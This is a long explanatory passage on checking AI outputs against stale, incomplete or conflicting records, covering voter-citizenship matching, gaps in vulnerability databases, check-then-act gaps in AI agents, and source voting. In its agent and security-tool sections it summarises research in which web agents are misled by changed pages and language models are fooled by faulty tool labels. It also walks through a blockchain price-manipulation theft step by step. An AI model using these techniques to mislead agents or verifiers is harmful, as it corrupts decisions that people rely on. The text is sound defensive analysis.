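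Eligible people outnumber ineligible people by about 5,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among the eligible can produce more false flags than there are ineligible people. A pipeline that looks for rare fabrications in a model's output has the same problem.

SAVE's flags in Texas were more reliable than those in the example. If 20% of them were wrong, SAVE wrongly flagged about 545 people, or one in 33,000 registered voters. An official who quotes only the one-in-33,000 rate gives a much better impression of the same results than one who quotes the 20% rate.

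The Washington Times explains that USCIS staff check by hand when SAVE flags someone who claims to be a citizen, and that the accuracy figures the agency reports to Congress measure how often staff got those checks right. That accuracy fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025, and the agency cut its target from 99% to 97%. The figures don't measure how often the automated match was right, and groups suing over the system told the Supreme Court in September 2026 that the government still hadn't published that rate.

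Manual review is a reasonable way to handle wrong flags if the reviewers have better information than the software. In the invented example, reviewers who were right 98% of the time would clear 980 of the 1,000 eligible people and keep the flags on 196 of the 200 ineligible ones. About nine in ten of the remaining flags would be correct. But if the reviewers consulted the same stale record, they would repeat its mistake. Passport records might help here, because a naturalised citizen with a US passport has already proved citizenship to the State Department, and The Washington Times lists that department's data among SAVE's sources.

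When the agency can't settle a case, the state agreements that ProPublica reviewed require election officials to take further steps to verify the flagged voter and, if those fail, to ask the voter for proof. A voter who misses the letter asking for proof can therefore lose their registration because of an outdated record.

A federal judge blocked the expanded system in June 2026 for violating privacy and other laws. The Supreme Court lifted that order in September while the case continues. It noted that federal law bars systematic removals within 90 days of an election but still allows individual inquiries. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026), published days before the November elections, reports that North Carolina sent letters to nearly 1,400 flagged voters two days before early voting began. The state election board confirmed that citizens could vote while it resolved the queries, but Human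 Rights Watch warned that people who received a letter might think they could not.

### Missing scores in the National Vulnerability Database

Some records are incomplete because the organisation that maintains them can't keep up. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists publicly known security flaws in software. Each flaw has a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, issued through a programme run by the non-profit MITRE. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the NVD, previously aimed to analyse every entry and add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products, which it calls enrichment.

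NIST (2026) ended that policy on 15 April 2026. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that began in 2024. It now enriches only entries that meet its priority criteria. It still lists the others but labels them "Lowest Priority" and doesn't schedule them for immediate work. It also moved the backlog of entries published before March 2026 into "Not Scheduled", except for flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, which it had always handled first.

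Two smaller changes affect entries that do have details. NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score to a CVE if the organisation that submitted it has already given one. If someone changes an entry after NIST has enriched it, NIST repeats its analysis only when it knows the change materially affects the result, so enriched entries can also become out of date.

Suppose a coding assistant recommends a software library and claims it has no serious known flaws. A pipeline looks up the library's CVEs and fails the claim if any of them has a severity score of 7 or more out of 10. When a score is missing, the result depends on how the software handles the gap. In SQL, the usual language for querying databases, a comparison with a missing value never counts as true, so a search for scores of 7 or more silently skips unscored entries. In another language, a programmer may replace missing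 scores with zero to stop the program from crashing. Either way, the pipeline treats the unscored flaw as harmless and passes the claim.

A missing product list can do more damage, because a scanner that finds flaws by matching product names may never retrieve the entry. The scanner then reports no known flaws and gives no sign that anything is missing. NIST warns that its criteria for enriching entries may not catch every flaw with a high potential impact. Users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular entry, but they can't do this if they never see the entry.

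The National Vulnerability Database takes in each CVE within an hour of publication, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Wants to Modernize National Vulnerability Database for AI Age*. A pipeline that checked only the age of its copy would classify every record as current, although a record's analysis might be months away or might never come.

The number of entries has continued to grow. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports more than 67,000 new CVEs by 18 September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. If NIST enriched as many as it did in 2025, more than half of the year's entries would lack its analysis. Many of those will still have a score from the submitter that software can use. However, the submitter is sometimes the company whose product has the flaw.

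Reform is at an early stage. In August, NIST asked for suggestions for modernising the NVD, including which work to automate with AI and which to leave to people. In September, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which sponsors the CVE programme, proposed ways to measure record quality but set no targets or deadlines. In IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026), Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 says that many businesses still treat a CVE record and its enrichment as one reliable source, and that this stopped being safe some time ago.

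### Changes between check and action

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by using software tools. It might read an invoice, check the supplier's bank details and then send a payment. The bank details could change after the check but before the payment. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. Operating systems had this problem long before language models existed, but agents lengthen the gap between check and use because a model may take several seconds to choose its next action.

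The staleness formula shows when accidental changes are likely enough to matter. If 5% of licences change status each year, the chance that a given licence changes during a ten-second gap is less than one in 10 million. For a ticket price that changes once a minute on average, the chance is about 15%. The formula doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately makes the change during the gap.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduced TOCTOU-Bench, a test set for this problem with 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that each need at least two tool calls. The researchers read through the correct sequence of calls for each task and checked whether a later call relied on information that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in the meantime. They found this weakness in 56 tasks. These were opportunities for something to go wrong, identified without carrying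 out any attacks.

They then tried three defences with the older model GPT-4o.

- Rewriting the user's request to encourage safer plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls found only 14% of the vulnerable plans that the agent actually produced. It knew what each tool did but not what the user wanted.
- Combining two risky calls into one tool removed the model's thinking time between them. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

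Together, the defences reduced the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The initial eight is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans the researchers found by hand. It is probably the monitor's own count, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, the figures leave out most of the vulnerabilities. The reduction in the gap from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, with all three defences, is more convincing.

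Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested whether changes of this kind mislead agents that use a web browser. They ran ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. On some pages, an advert or pop-up moved into the place the agent was about to click. On others, a value changed, such as a ticket price that rose from $500 to $700 after the user had set a limit of $600. On a third group, a login code or puzzle expired before the agent could submit it.

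Every agent failed in at least one of these ways. Three of the ten resisted the moving adverts because they selected a button by its identity in the page's code rather than by its position on the screen. They still bought the ticket at $700, because the button was the right one and only the price had changed.

### Time stamps and maximum ages

The simplest defence against stale records is to store the date when somebody last confirmed each field, and to stop using the field once that date is too old. A single date for the whole record can mislead, because a Social Security record with an address updated last month may contain citizenship information from 30 years ago.

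The formula gives a starting point for the maximum age of a copy. If facts change at rate λ per year and the builder will accept a stale share of at most *s*, a copy can be up to about *s*/λ years old. For example, if 5% of licences change each year and the builder accepts a stale share of 0.1%, the maximum age is 0.001/0.05 = 0.02 years, or about a week.

The limit can also depend on what the field contains. People often gain US citizenship but seldom lose it, so an old "citizen" entry is still good evidence, while an old "noncitizen" entry is weak. A matching system could accept the first and require a newer source for the second. This would take little extra work and would target the errors that the state reviews found.

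With a weekly limit, the pipeline downloads the register about 50 times a year instead of four, and it has to abstain whenever its copy has expired and the source is unavailable. The limit controls only the age of the copy, so if the board takes three days to enter a suspension, a copy downloaded a minute ago can still be three days behind.

Timestamps can be wrong too. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, reports that MITRE plans in 2027 to retire the old system responsible for the errors. The 87% figure covers only MITRE's own recent records, not the whole CVE list. A pipeline can partly guard against such errors by also storing the time it first received each record.

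### A separate value for "unknown"

A yes/no field has to keep "unknown" apart from "no", as with the licence check described earlier. In the coding example, the rule should pass a library only if every flaw has a score below 7, fail it if any score is 7 or more, and otherwise abstain. It should also abstain if the look-up may not have covered the product.

SAVE already has something like this third value. According to ProPublica, early results from 2025 identified 96.3% of voters as citizens and 0.04% as noncitizens. For another 3.1%, SAVE either couldn't find the person or needed more information. Most of the rest had died. If SAVE had treated that 3.1% as noncitizens, it would have flagged nearly 80 times as many people.

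The drawback is that someone has to resolve the unknown cases. SAVE had checked about 33 million voters at around that time, so 3.1% would be roughly a million people. Builders may be tempted to avoid this work by having a later step treat "unknown" as a definite answer, which brings the original problem back. A scanner that ignores unscored flaws treats "unknown" as safe. Utah did the opposite, restricting voters whose citizenship was unknown. According to Human Rights Watch, it wrote to thousands of people whom SAVE had flagged, and in October 2026 it sent ballots for federal races only to more than 4,000 who hadn't replied. Many of the voters whose citizenship the state couldn't verify were older people who had registered when it didn't ask for documents.

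### Checking again before acting

An agent can repeat its check immediately before it acts. Jiang and colleagues built a version of this for web pages. While the model is choosing its next step, the browser records any change to the page's content or layout. Just before the click, the software checks that record. If anything relevant has changed, it cancels the click and tells the user.

They added this to one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent had acted on outdated information in all 14 cases without the defence, but never did so with it. Warning the model in its instructions to watch for page updates made no difference, presumably because it can't detect a change that happens after it has checked the page.

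The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and reduced the gap from about ten seconds to 0.13 seconds. For a price that changes once a minute on average, the chance that it changes during the gap falls from 15% to about 0.2%. An attacker would also find it harder to time a change to fall within the shorter gap, since it starts only when the model has finished its reasoning and the attacker can't see when that is.

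The main drawback is false alarms. Many pages refresh their adverts constantly, and the software may cancel a correct click because of an unrelated change. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but don't report how often it happens. Their test also counts a cancelled action as a success, so it doesn't measure how often the user would eventually get the ticket. For a register, a second check means a second look-up before every action, and it will find only changes already entered in the register.

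### Joining the check and the action

The gap disappears only if the check and the action happen as a single step that nothing can interrupt. Databases have offered this for decades. The software sends one command that makes the change only if certain conditions still hold, instead of reading a record, deciding and then writing as separate steps.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how well such commands work for agents. They used 16 typical operations on computer systems, such as restarting a job or making a new version of a dataset live. In most trials, they changed the database just before the agent's command took effect. Some changes were harmful, such as marking the dataset as having failed its tests, while others were harmless, such as adding an audit note. The table shows how four approaches performed.

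| Approach | Unsafe actions, share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Check, then act separately | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Act only if the record is unchanged | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Act only if the stated conditions still hold | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |

A separate check did no better than no check because the researchers made every change between the check and the action. When changes came at random times, it allowed unsafe actions in at most 0.2% of attempts. A repeat check may therefore be enough for accidental changes, while combining the check and the action in one step is worthwhile when someone might time a change deliberately or a single failure would be serious.

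Both kinds of joined check stopped every unsafe action in the main test, but requiring an unchanged record also blocks most harmless changes. Testing the stated conditions avoids this but depends on the builder having stated all of them. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers that the conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval, and the condition check let all five through. Requiring an unchanged record stopped three. The other two were in different database tables, which neither check covered. The researchers prevented one of these by making both processes wait for the same lock, which raised the typical time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds in a separate test.

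The software itself also has to keep track of which version of a record the agent saw. When the researchers relied on the version numbers that the models wrote in their requests, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe actions, because the models sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version.

The information an agent receives after a blocked action also affects whether it tries that action again. When the software reported only that the version had changed and supplied a possibly outdated copy, the agents repeated the unsafe action 48% of the time. When it named the failed condition and gave the current value, they did so 1.6% of the time. The tests used small models, so larger ones may respond differently, but providing a precise error message takes almost no effort.

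These checks take negligible time. The harder requirement is that the same system must control both the record and the action. When Zheng and colleagues put the permission check in a separate service, 9.1% of trials ended in an unsafe action, because someone could withdraw the permission after the service had answered. The homeowner's assistant faces the same problem, since the licensing board runs the register and a bank makes the payment. One option Zheng and colleagues suggest is a token that the second system verifies as it acts. The board could issue an approval that expires after a minute, and the bank could refuse to release the deposit without a valid one. The board would have to build that service, and it could still suspend the firm during the minute.

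## When authoritative sources disagree

When a pipeline consults several sources, they will sometimes conflict. Taking a vote helps resolve the conflict only if the sources describe the same thing at the same point in time and use the same definition.

Suppose the licensing board's register lists the roofing firm as suspended, while four other websites list it as clear. The table gives four possible explanations.

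| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A clerk typed another firm's status into the entry | Combine the sources, or look at the original document |
| Different dates | The websites copied the register before the suspension | Use the entry that somebody confirmed most recently |
| Different things | The register lists the firm's licence, the websites its owner's personal licence | Match the records again by licence number |
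| Different definitions | The websites count any unexpired licence as clear, while the board also requires insurance | Use the definition that the claim needs |

Sources should be put to a majority vote only when they disagree because of an error. If the websites are out of date, their four old entries will outvote the board's correct one. A missing entry, such as a vulnerability with no severity score in the National Vulnerability Database, shouldn't count for either side.

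### Why sources disagree in practice

Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, counted these causes in data collected in 2011 from 55 websites with stock prices and 38 with flight times. The study used no AI model. They chose the two fields because they expected the data to be clean, but about 70% of the items had different values on different websites.

They examined 25 items in each field by hand. For stocks, about half of the disagreement came from different definitions or from confusion over which company a symbol referred to, 34% came from outdated values, and only about 14% came from mistakes. For flights, 56% came from mistakes, 33% from different definitions and 11% from outdated values. These shares are rough because the samples were small and included the five items with the most conflicting values in each field.

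Sources defined the same terms differently. Some websites gave a company's dividend per quarter and others per year. Some counted a flight as departed when it left the gate and others when it took off. Bloomberg matched the researchers' answer key on only 83% of stock items, possibly because it defined some statistics differently from most websites. A pipeline that scored sources by how often they matched the majority would rate Bloomberg as unreliable.

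The pattern of disagreement can help identify the cause. A website that often differs from the majority on dividends but seldom on prices probably defines dividends differently. Mistakes tend to be more scattered. A source that has stopped updating will differ on almost everything that changes. One stock website hadn't updated its data for over a month, and removing it raised the share of items with a single agreed value from 17% to 37%.

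Some researchers ask a language model to identify why sources disagree. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reproduces a prompt with five categories: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research findings, outdated information, and misinformation. Knowing the category can greatly improve a model's answers. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) tested models that answer from search results. On questions with conflicting opinions, answers scored 36 with an ordinary prompt, 70–73 when the model had to work out the type of conflict itself, and 88 when the researchers supplied it. But on questions with no conflict, asking the model to look for one lowered the score from 78 to 71–75.

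### How much a vote helps

Suppose three sources each give the wrong answer to a yes/no question 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two sources are wrong or if all three are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.

If all three sources copied the same upstream record, they are always right or wrong together, so the majority is wrong 5% of the time. The second and third sources add no evidence, although the pipeline's log would show unanimous agreement.

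Most real cases fall in between. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) attributes errors shared by language models to a hidden common cause, which is sometimes present and makes many of them give the same wrong answer. The same idea applies to registers. If a common cause makes all three sources wrong in 1% of cases, and each still has a total error rate of 5%, the majority is wrong about 1.5% of the time, twice the rate for independent sources. Adding more sources of this kind cannot reduce the rate below 1%.

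With only two independent sources, the pipeline can give a verdict when they agree and abstain otherwise. At the same error rates, it would abstain on 9.5% of questions and give a wrong verdict on 0.25%. That is fewer wrong verdicts than a vote among three sources would give, but somebody has to resolve the abstentions.

Copying made majority voting less accurate in the flight data. Li and colleagues found that 16 of the 38 websites belonged to five groups that shared their data. The nine websites in the two largest groups were right only 53–71% of the time. Choosing the most common value gave the correct answer for 86.4% of items, and keeping only one website from each group raised this to 92.7%. For stocks, where most of the copied data were accurate, the same change raised accuracy only from 90.8% to 92.3%.

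Copying also made the size of a majority misleading. When between 50% and 60% of the flight websites agreed on a value, that value was right only half the time. Accuracy was highest with only the best nine flight websites or the best five stock websites, and adding the rest reduced it. The stock results need some caution because the answer key was itself a vote among five popular websites. The flight answer key came from the airlines' own websites.

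Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying, since sources that err independently seldom give the same wrong answer. A method that looked for shared mistakes and discounted suspected copies was right on 94.3% of flight items. On stocks it was right on 89.2%, slightly worse than a simple vote, because it treated tiny differences from the correct number as mistakes and so wrongly flagged many websites as copying each other.

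A vote also ignores the evidence behind each answer. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) studied groups of language models in which most members followed instructions favouring the same wrong answer. A minority could spot the mistake but couldn't change the result of a vote on finished answers. When the models instead took turns adding to one line of reasoning, the minority could insert corrections before the answer was complete, and accuracy improved substantially. Similarly, a pipeline could request the document behind each register entry, because one signed suspension order is better evidence than four unexplained entries reading "clear".

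### Weighting the more reliable sources

If a builder knows how often each source is right, the pipeline can give more accurate sources more weight. For independent sources and a yes/no question, the best weight for a source with accuracy *p* is the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A source that is right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.6, and one that is right 90% of the time has 2.2. One 99% source therefore outweighs two 90% sources but not three.

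The weights also show how close a decision is. If the 99% source lists a licence as clear and the two 90% sources list it as suspended, the odds that it is clear are 99 to 81, or about 55%, assuming both statuses were equally likely beforehand. A pipeline that always took the heavier side would accept the licence, although abstaining would be more sensible.

Builders often don't know how accurate their sources are because they have no correct answers to compare them with. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating accuracy from agreement alone. In its simplest form, it begins with the majority answer to each question and measures how often each source differs from it. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to sources that seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The full method estimates each source's error rate separately for each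 type of answer, so it can identify a source that often misses suspensions but rarely reports false ones.

Weighting sources by how often they agree with the others works well when most sources are reasonably accurate and their errors are independent. It can fail when sources copy each other, because copies agree even when they are wrong. Suppose three websites copy a record that is wrong 20% of the time, while two independent registers are each wrong 5% of the time. The copies always form the majority, so the method estimates their error rate as zero. It counts each register as wrong whenever it differs from the copies, which happens 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 23% of the time, and therefore gives the least weight to the two most accurate sources.

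Similarly, in the flight data, TruthFinder, which also estimates reliability from agreement, was right on only 79.3% of items, compared with 86.4% for a simple vote. When Li and colleagues gave it the websites' true accuracy, it was right on 95.7%. Checking a sample of each source's records against the original documents would provide that information and is probably more useful than a more elaborate formula.

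### Language models with unreliable tools

Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, tested how language models resolve disagreements between computer security tools. Security teams use several tools that label network traffic as harmless or as a type of attack, and some now have a language model read the labels and decide what happened. The model usually doesn't see the traffic itself, so its verdict depends on how it reconciles the labels.

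The traffic came from a laboratory dataset recorded in 2017. It contains about 1.8 million flows, each of which summarises one exchange between computers. Zhang sorted them into harmless traffic and five types of attack, and built four detection tools:

- two machine-learning classifiers, each more than 99.99% accurate
- a rule-based detector, 99.3% accurate
- an anomaly detector that could only label a flow as normal or anomalous, 81.3% accurate.

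Zhang then made one, two or three of the tools give the same wrong label. Attacks were labelled "harmless", and harmless flows were labelled as a randomly chosen attack. The wrong labels had the same confidence scores that the tools normally gave to correct ones, so the scores didn't reveal the change. In some runs the same tools were wrong throughout, and in others the faulty tools changed from flow to flow.

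The main language models were Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Zhang also ran Qwen models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters to see whether size mattered.

The proposed remedy, Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification, adds a comparison with the raw traffic measurements, which the faulty tools can't alter. It works as follows.

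1. The software counts each tool's label equally and ignores the reported confidence.
2. It compares the flow with stored examples of each type of traffic. The score for a type is the distance to the nearest example of any other type, divided by the distance to the nearest example of this one. A score above 1 supports that type.
3. If at most one tool dissents and the comparison supports the leading label, the software accepts it.
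4. Otherwise, either a fixed rule or a language model decides. The rule chooses whichever of the two leading labels has the higher score, and abstains if neither score is above 1. The language model receives the tools' labels and the scores, and may also abstain.

The table shows the share of flows that each approach labelled correctly. Abstentions count as errors, and the ranges cover both patterns of faulty tools.

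| Approach | No faulty tools | One of four | Two of four | Three of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 71–72% | 28–31% | 0% |
| Vote weighted by measured accuracy | 100% | 98% | 53–55% | 7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 100% | 87–100% | 45–84% | 0% |
| Qwen 7B alone | 100% | 64–72% | 29–34% | 7–8% |
| Llama 8B alone | 97% | 50–54% | 16–21% | 0% |
| Weighted vote with the comparison as a fifth voter | 100% | 100% | 86–87% | 53–54% |
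| Proposed check with a fixed rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80–83% |
| Proposed check with Qwen 7B | 100% | 100% | 91–92% | 87–88% |
| Proposed check with Llama 8B | 100% | 100% | 89–90% | 84% |

When one tool was faulty, the language models on their own did no better than a simple vote and much worse than a weighted vote. Asking them to reason step by step raised Llama's accuracy to 86–88% with one faulty tool, but neither model exceeded 13% with three faulty tools. No method that relied only on the tools did well with three faulty, because most of the evidence was then false and consistent.

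With one or two faulty tools, the models usually abstained instead of adopting the wrong label, but they also abstained when the answer was easy to work out. Zhang selected 300 flows on which the tools disagreed without any interference. The weighted vote, Dawid–Skene and the fixed rule were all at least 99% accurate on these flows. Llama abstained on 63% and was right on 37%, and reasoning step by step reduced its accuracy to 23%. When the models explained why they had abstained on manipulated evidence, 94% of the explanations cited conflict between the tools, even when three of the four agreed.

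With one faulty tool, Qwen 7B abstained on 1% of flows when the tool reported 50% confidence in its wrong label and on 13% when it reported 99%. The 14B version abstained more often at every confidence level. An attacker who controlled a single tool might therefore be unable to choose the verdict but could still send many cases to human reviewers.

### Why the independent check helped

The comparison helped because it used evidence that the faulty tools couldn't change. In the main test, the comparison alone labelled every flow correctly, so the tools added nothing to its accuracy. The high scores for the proposed check therefore mainly show the benefit of having a perfect independent source. They also show that it matters how a pipeline uses that source, because three faulty tools could outvote the comparison when it was only a fifth voter, but not when it tested the tools' leading labels.

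The fixed rule made no errors with up to two faulty tools. It selects the larger of two numbers, so it can't misread the comparison. Language models using the same comparison made errors and often misread it. Zhang examined 307 cases in which a more complex version of the check had led a model to adopt the false label. The comparison supported the correct label in every case, but 88% of the models' explanations cited it as support for the false one.

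With three faulty tools, the language models scored higher than the rule, but only one of the four differences was statistically significant. Llama adopted the false label on 6–8% of the manipulated flows, while the rule never did and lost accuracy by abstaining. The rule's behaviour would be preferable for a licence check.

The more complex version also weighted the tools using Dawid–Skene. When the same two tools were faulty throughout, the method rated them as almost perfectly reliable. This often removed the correct label from the two candidates passed to the independent comparison, which then could not recover it. Weighting the tools equally raised the fixed rule's accuracy from 77% to 100% in that setting.

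Zhang also tried explicitly naming the label that the comparison supported and having the model repeat that label before giving its verdict. Accuracy rose to 94–100% in all conditions. Zhang made this change after examining failures in the test data, and so treats the improvement as a hypothesis.

### When the independent check is also unreliable

In a further test, Zhang mislabeled 5–30% of the stored examples, which reduced the accuracy of the comparison alone to between 90% and 59%. With at most one faulty tool, the proposed check was now about as inaccurate as the comparison, and it even overruled four correct tools. Using the comparison as a fifth voter kept accuracy at 98% or higher because the correct tools outvoted its mistakes.

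The result reversed when more tools were faulty. With two faulty tools, the proposed check did better at every noise level. With three, the version with a language model was right on 52–81% of flows, compared with 7–27% for the fifth-voter method. The best design therefore depends on how many tools are likely to fail together and how accurate the independent check is. A builder can measure the check's accuracy on known cases, but it is harder to estimate how many tools an attacker might control.

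The fixed rule was also safer when the comparison was wrong. It abstained on 87–92% of those flows, while Qwen accepted the wrong answer almost every time.

These tests were simpler than a real attack. The faulty tools followed a fixed pattern and didn't adapt to the defence. An attacker who changed the traffic itself could mislead both the tools and the comparison, and one who chose which stored examples to mislabel might do more damage than random errors did. The language models were also small and are now old, so larger ones may weigh the evidence better. The problem also occurs in other tasks. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave 14 models false results from a web search, another language model and a program that runs code. None consistently resisted the false results across all three tools.

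### Medians and Byzantine agreement

Prices and measurements need a different method because honest sources rarely give the same number. A common choice is the median, the middle value when the numbers are in order. Suppose three honest sources give 100, 101 and 102, and two dishonest ones both give 1,000. The average is about 461, but the median is 102.

If at most *f* of at least 2*f* + 1 values are false, the median always stays within the range of the honest values. *AutoPilot* (2026) gives a short proof. For the median to be higher than every honest value, more than *f* values would have to lie above the honest range, but at most *f* are false. The same argument applies at the lower end. With five sources, the median therefore stays within the honest range even if two values are false. Attackers can still move the median within that range, which may matter if the honest values are far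 apart.

To use the limit, the builder must know how many sources could fail. If three of the five copy the same upstream record, a single mistake in that record produces three false values, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Sometimes several computers collect the values separately but must all act on the same answer. A faulty computer may send different values to different partners, which engineers call a Byzantine fault. Standard agreement protocols tolerate *f* faulty computers out of at least 3*f* + 1, so fewer than a third can be faulty. With only three computers, if A receives "clear" from B but C reports that B sent it "suspended", A can't tell whether B or C is faulty.

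This limit applies if a computer can't prove what another one sent, or if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. With digital signatures and a known maximum delay, some protocols work as long as fewer than half of the computers are faulty. In either case, the protocol guarantees only that the non-faulty computers agree on an answer, which may be false.

The two methods can be combined. In *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (2025), the computers first agree on the value each participant reported, then take the median of those values. A pipeline that runs on one computer doesn't need the agreement step.

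### Price feeds for blockchain contracts

Lending services on blockchains have used these methods with large sums at stake. A blockchain contract is a program that runs on many computers, which must all get the same result. The contract can't look up a price itself because each computer might find a different one, so it relies on a price feed. The feeds and attacks described here didn't involve language models.

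Park, Bastani and Kim (2022), in *ACon²*, give a simplified example of how profitable a false price can be. A service lends customers up to two-thirds of the value of their deposits. With the cryptocurrency ether (ETH) at $400, a deposit of 375 ETH is worth $150,000 and allows a loan of $100,000. An attacker spends $2 million buying ether on one small exchange, which raises the price there to $1,733. If the lending service uses that exchange's price, the same deposit now allows a loan of $433,333. The attacker takes the loan, sells the purchased ether back and never repays the loan.

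*A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) lists the usual ways of combining prices from several sources: taking the median, weighting each source by the money its operator has deposited as a guarantee, or weighting each source by its past accuracy. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) also describes feeds that average a price over time. A longer averaging period makes a brief manipulation less effective but delays the response to genuine changes.

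Park and colleagues developed a method that returns a range of prices. It uses each source's recent history to predict a range for that source's next price, then keeps only the prices that fall within enough of these ranges. If there are three sources and one may be false, a price must fall within at least two ranges. If no price qualifies, it returns no price. When each of the three ranges misses the true price at most 0.33% of the time, the combined range misses it at most about 1% of the time.

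The test used data from a theft of about $15.6 million from the lending service Inverse Finance on 2 April 2022. The attacker bought large amounts of the token INV on the exchange SushiSwap. The table shows how many INV tokens one ETH was worth at each source, and the rate each method would have given.

| Time | SushiSwap | Uniswap | Coinbase | Median | Time average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
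| 11:03:50 | 9.37 | 9.18 | 9.14 | 9.18 | 8.85 | 8.91–9.64 |
| 11:04:00 | 0.17 | 9.18 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 8.86 | 8.91–9.45 |
| 11:04:10 | 4.60 | 5.30 | 9.00 | 5.30 | 0.17 | No price |
| 11:04:20 | 4.60 | 5.30 | 9.00 | 5.30 | 0.17 | 5.03–5.11 |

The time average, which Inverse Finance relied on, did worst because it used only SushiSwap's prices and covered too short a period. The median and the range both withstood the initial manipulation. Within ten seconds, other traders exploited the price difference between the exchanges, and their trades moved the price on Uniswap too. The median then fell to 5.30 with no indication that anything was wrong, while the range method abstained.

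But ten seconds later, the range method gave a range of only 5.03–5.11, although the sources were as far apart as before. The predicted ranges for SushiSwap and Uniswap had shifted slightly and now overlapped. No source had given a price inside the overlap. A lender that treated a narrow range as a sign of certainty would have been misled.

The guarantee didn't cover this situation because it assumes that honest exchanges have essentially the same price, and at that moment they didn't. With three sources, updating and combining the ranges also took about 20 times as much computation as an ordinary trade. The method's accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe the true price. Park and colleagues used the median as a substitute, so their figures can't be used to tell whether the method is more accurate than the median.

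Weights based on past accuracy have a different weakness. In *Safeguarding the Truth of High-Value Price Oracle Task*, Xian, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that a dishonest source can report correctly on many small transactions, earn a high weight, and then lie about a large one. Their method immediately reduces a source's weight if the value it currently reports is far from the others, and makes behaviour on large transactions count for more. In their experiments, this reduced the potential loss from such attacks by 66.5% compared with an earlier method. The method assumes that fewer than half of the sources and fewer than a third of the computers collecting the prices are dishonest.

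The system also discourages copying. Each computer first publishes a fingerprint of its answer and reveals the answer later, so the others can't copy it in time.

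## How written requirements become faulty rules

A pipeline can read a correct, current and undisputed record and still give the wrong verdict, because its rule may not match what people wanted. People write a policy to serve a purpose, and then they or their software turn the policy into logic. To apply the logic, the pipeline must express each new case in the rule's variables, the named facts the logic refers to.

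Suppose a company wants settled employees to have time with a new child, and its handbook grants parental leave to full-time staff after 12 months.

| Step | In this example | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose to written policy | "Settled employees" becomes "full-time staff after 12 months" | Someone who has worked part-time for ten years, whom the company may have wanted to include |
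| Written policy to logic | The sentence becomes a formula about full-time status and months of service | The 12-month condition, or an exception on another page |
| New case to variables | "I've been here two years" becomes a number of months | The unit, or a fact that has no variable |

Later steps can't restore what an earlier one lost. A flawless translation of the handbook into logic would still exclude the part-time employee, and comparing the logic with the handbook wouldn't reveal the problem.

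Even a short requirement can have several formal translations. "After 12 months" might mean at least 12 months or more than 12. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) looks for ambiguity in software requirements by checking whether a single requirement produces formal versions that aren't equivalent.

### From a handbook to a verdict

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that automates the last two steps in the table. The service, part of the Amazon Bedrock platform, compares a chatbot's answers with a customer's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, describes how it works.

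The software splits the policy document into passages. A language model finds the statements in each passage that it can express in logic and writes variables and rules for them. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. The customer can inspect the result, correct it and try it on sample questions before using it.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this rule for parental leave:

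If `isFullTime` is true and `tenureMonths` > 12, then `eligibleForParentalLeave` is true.

When the chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the exchange into stated facts and claims. From "I'm a full-time employee and I've been here for 18 months", they should extract `isFullTime` = true and `tenureMonths` = 18. The answer "Yes, you are eligible" becomes the claim `eligibleForParentalLeave` = true. A solver, which is a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true together, then compares the facts and the claim with the rules. The main verdicts are:

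- **VALID:** the rules and the stated facts together prove the claim.
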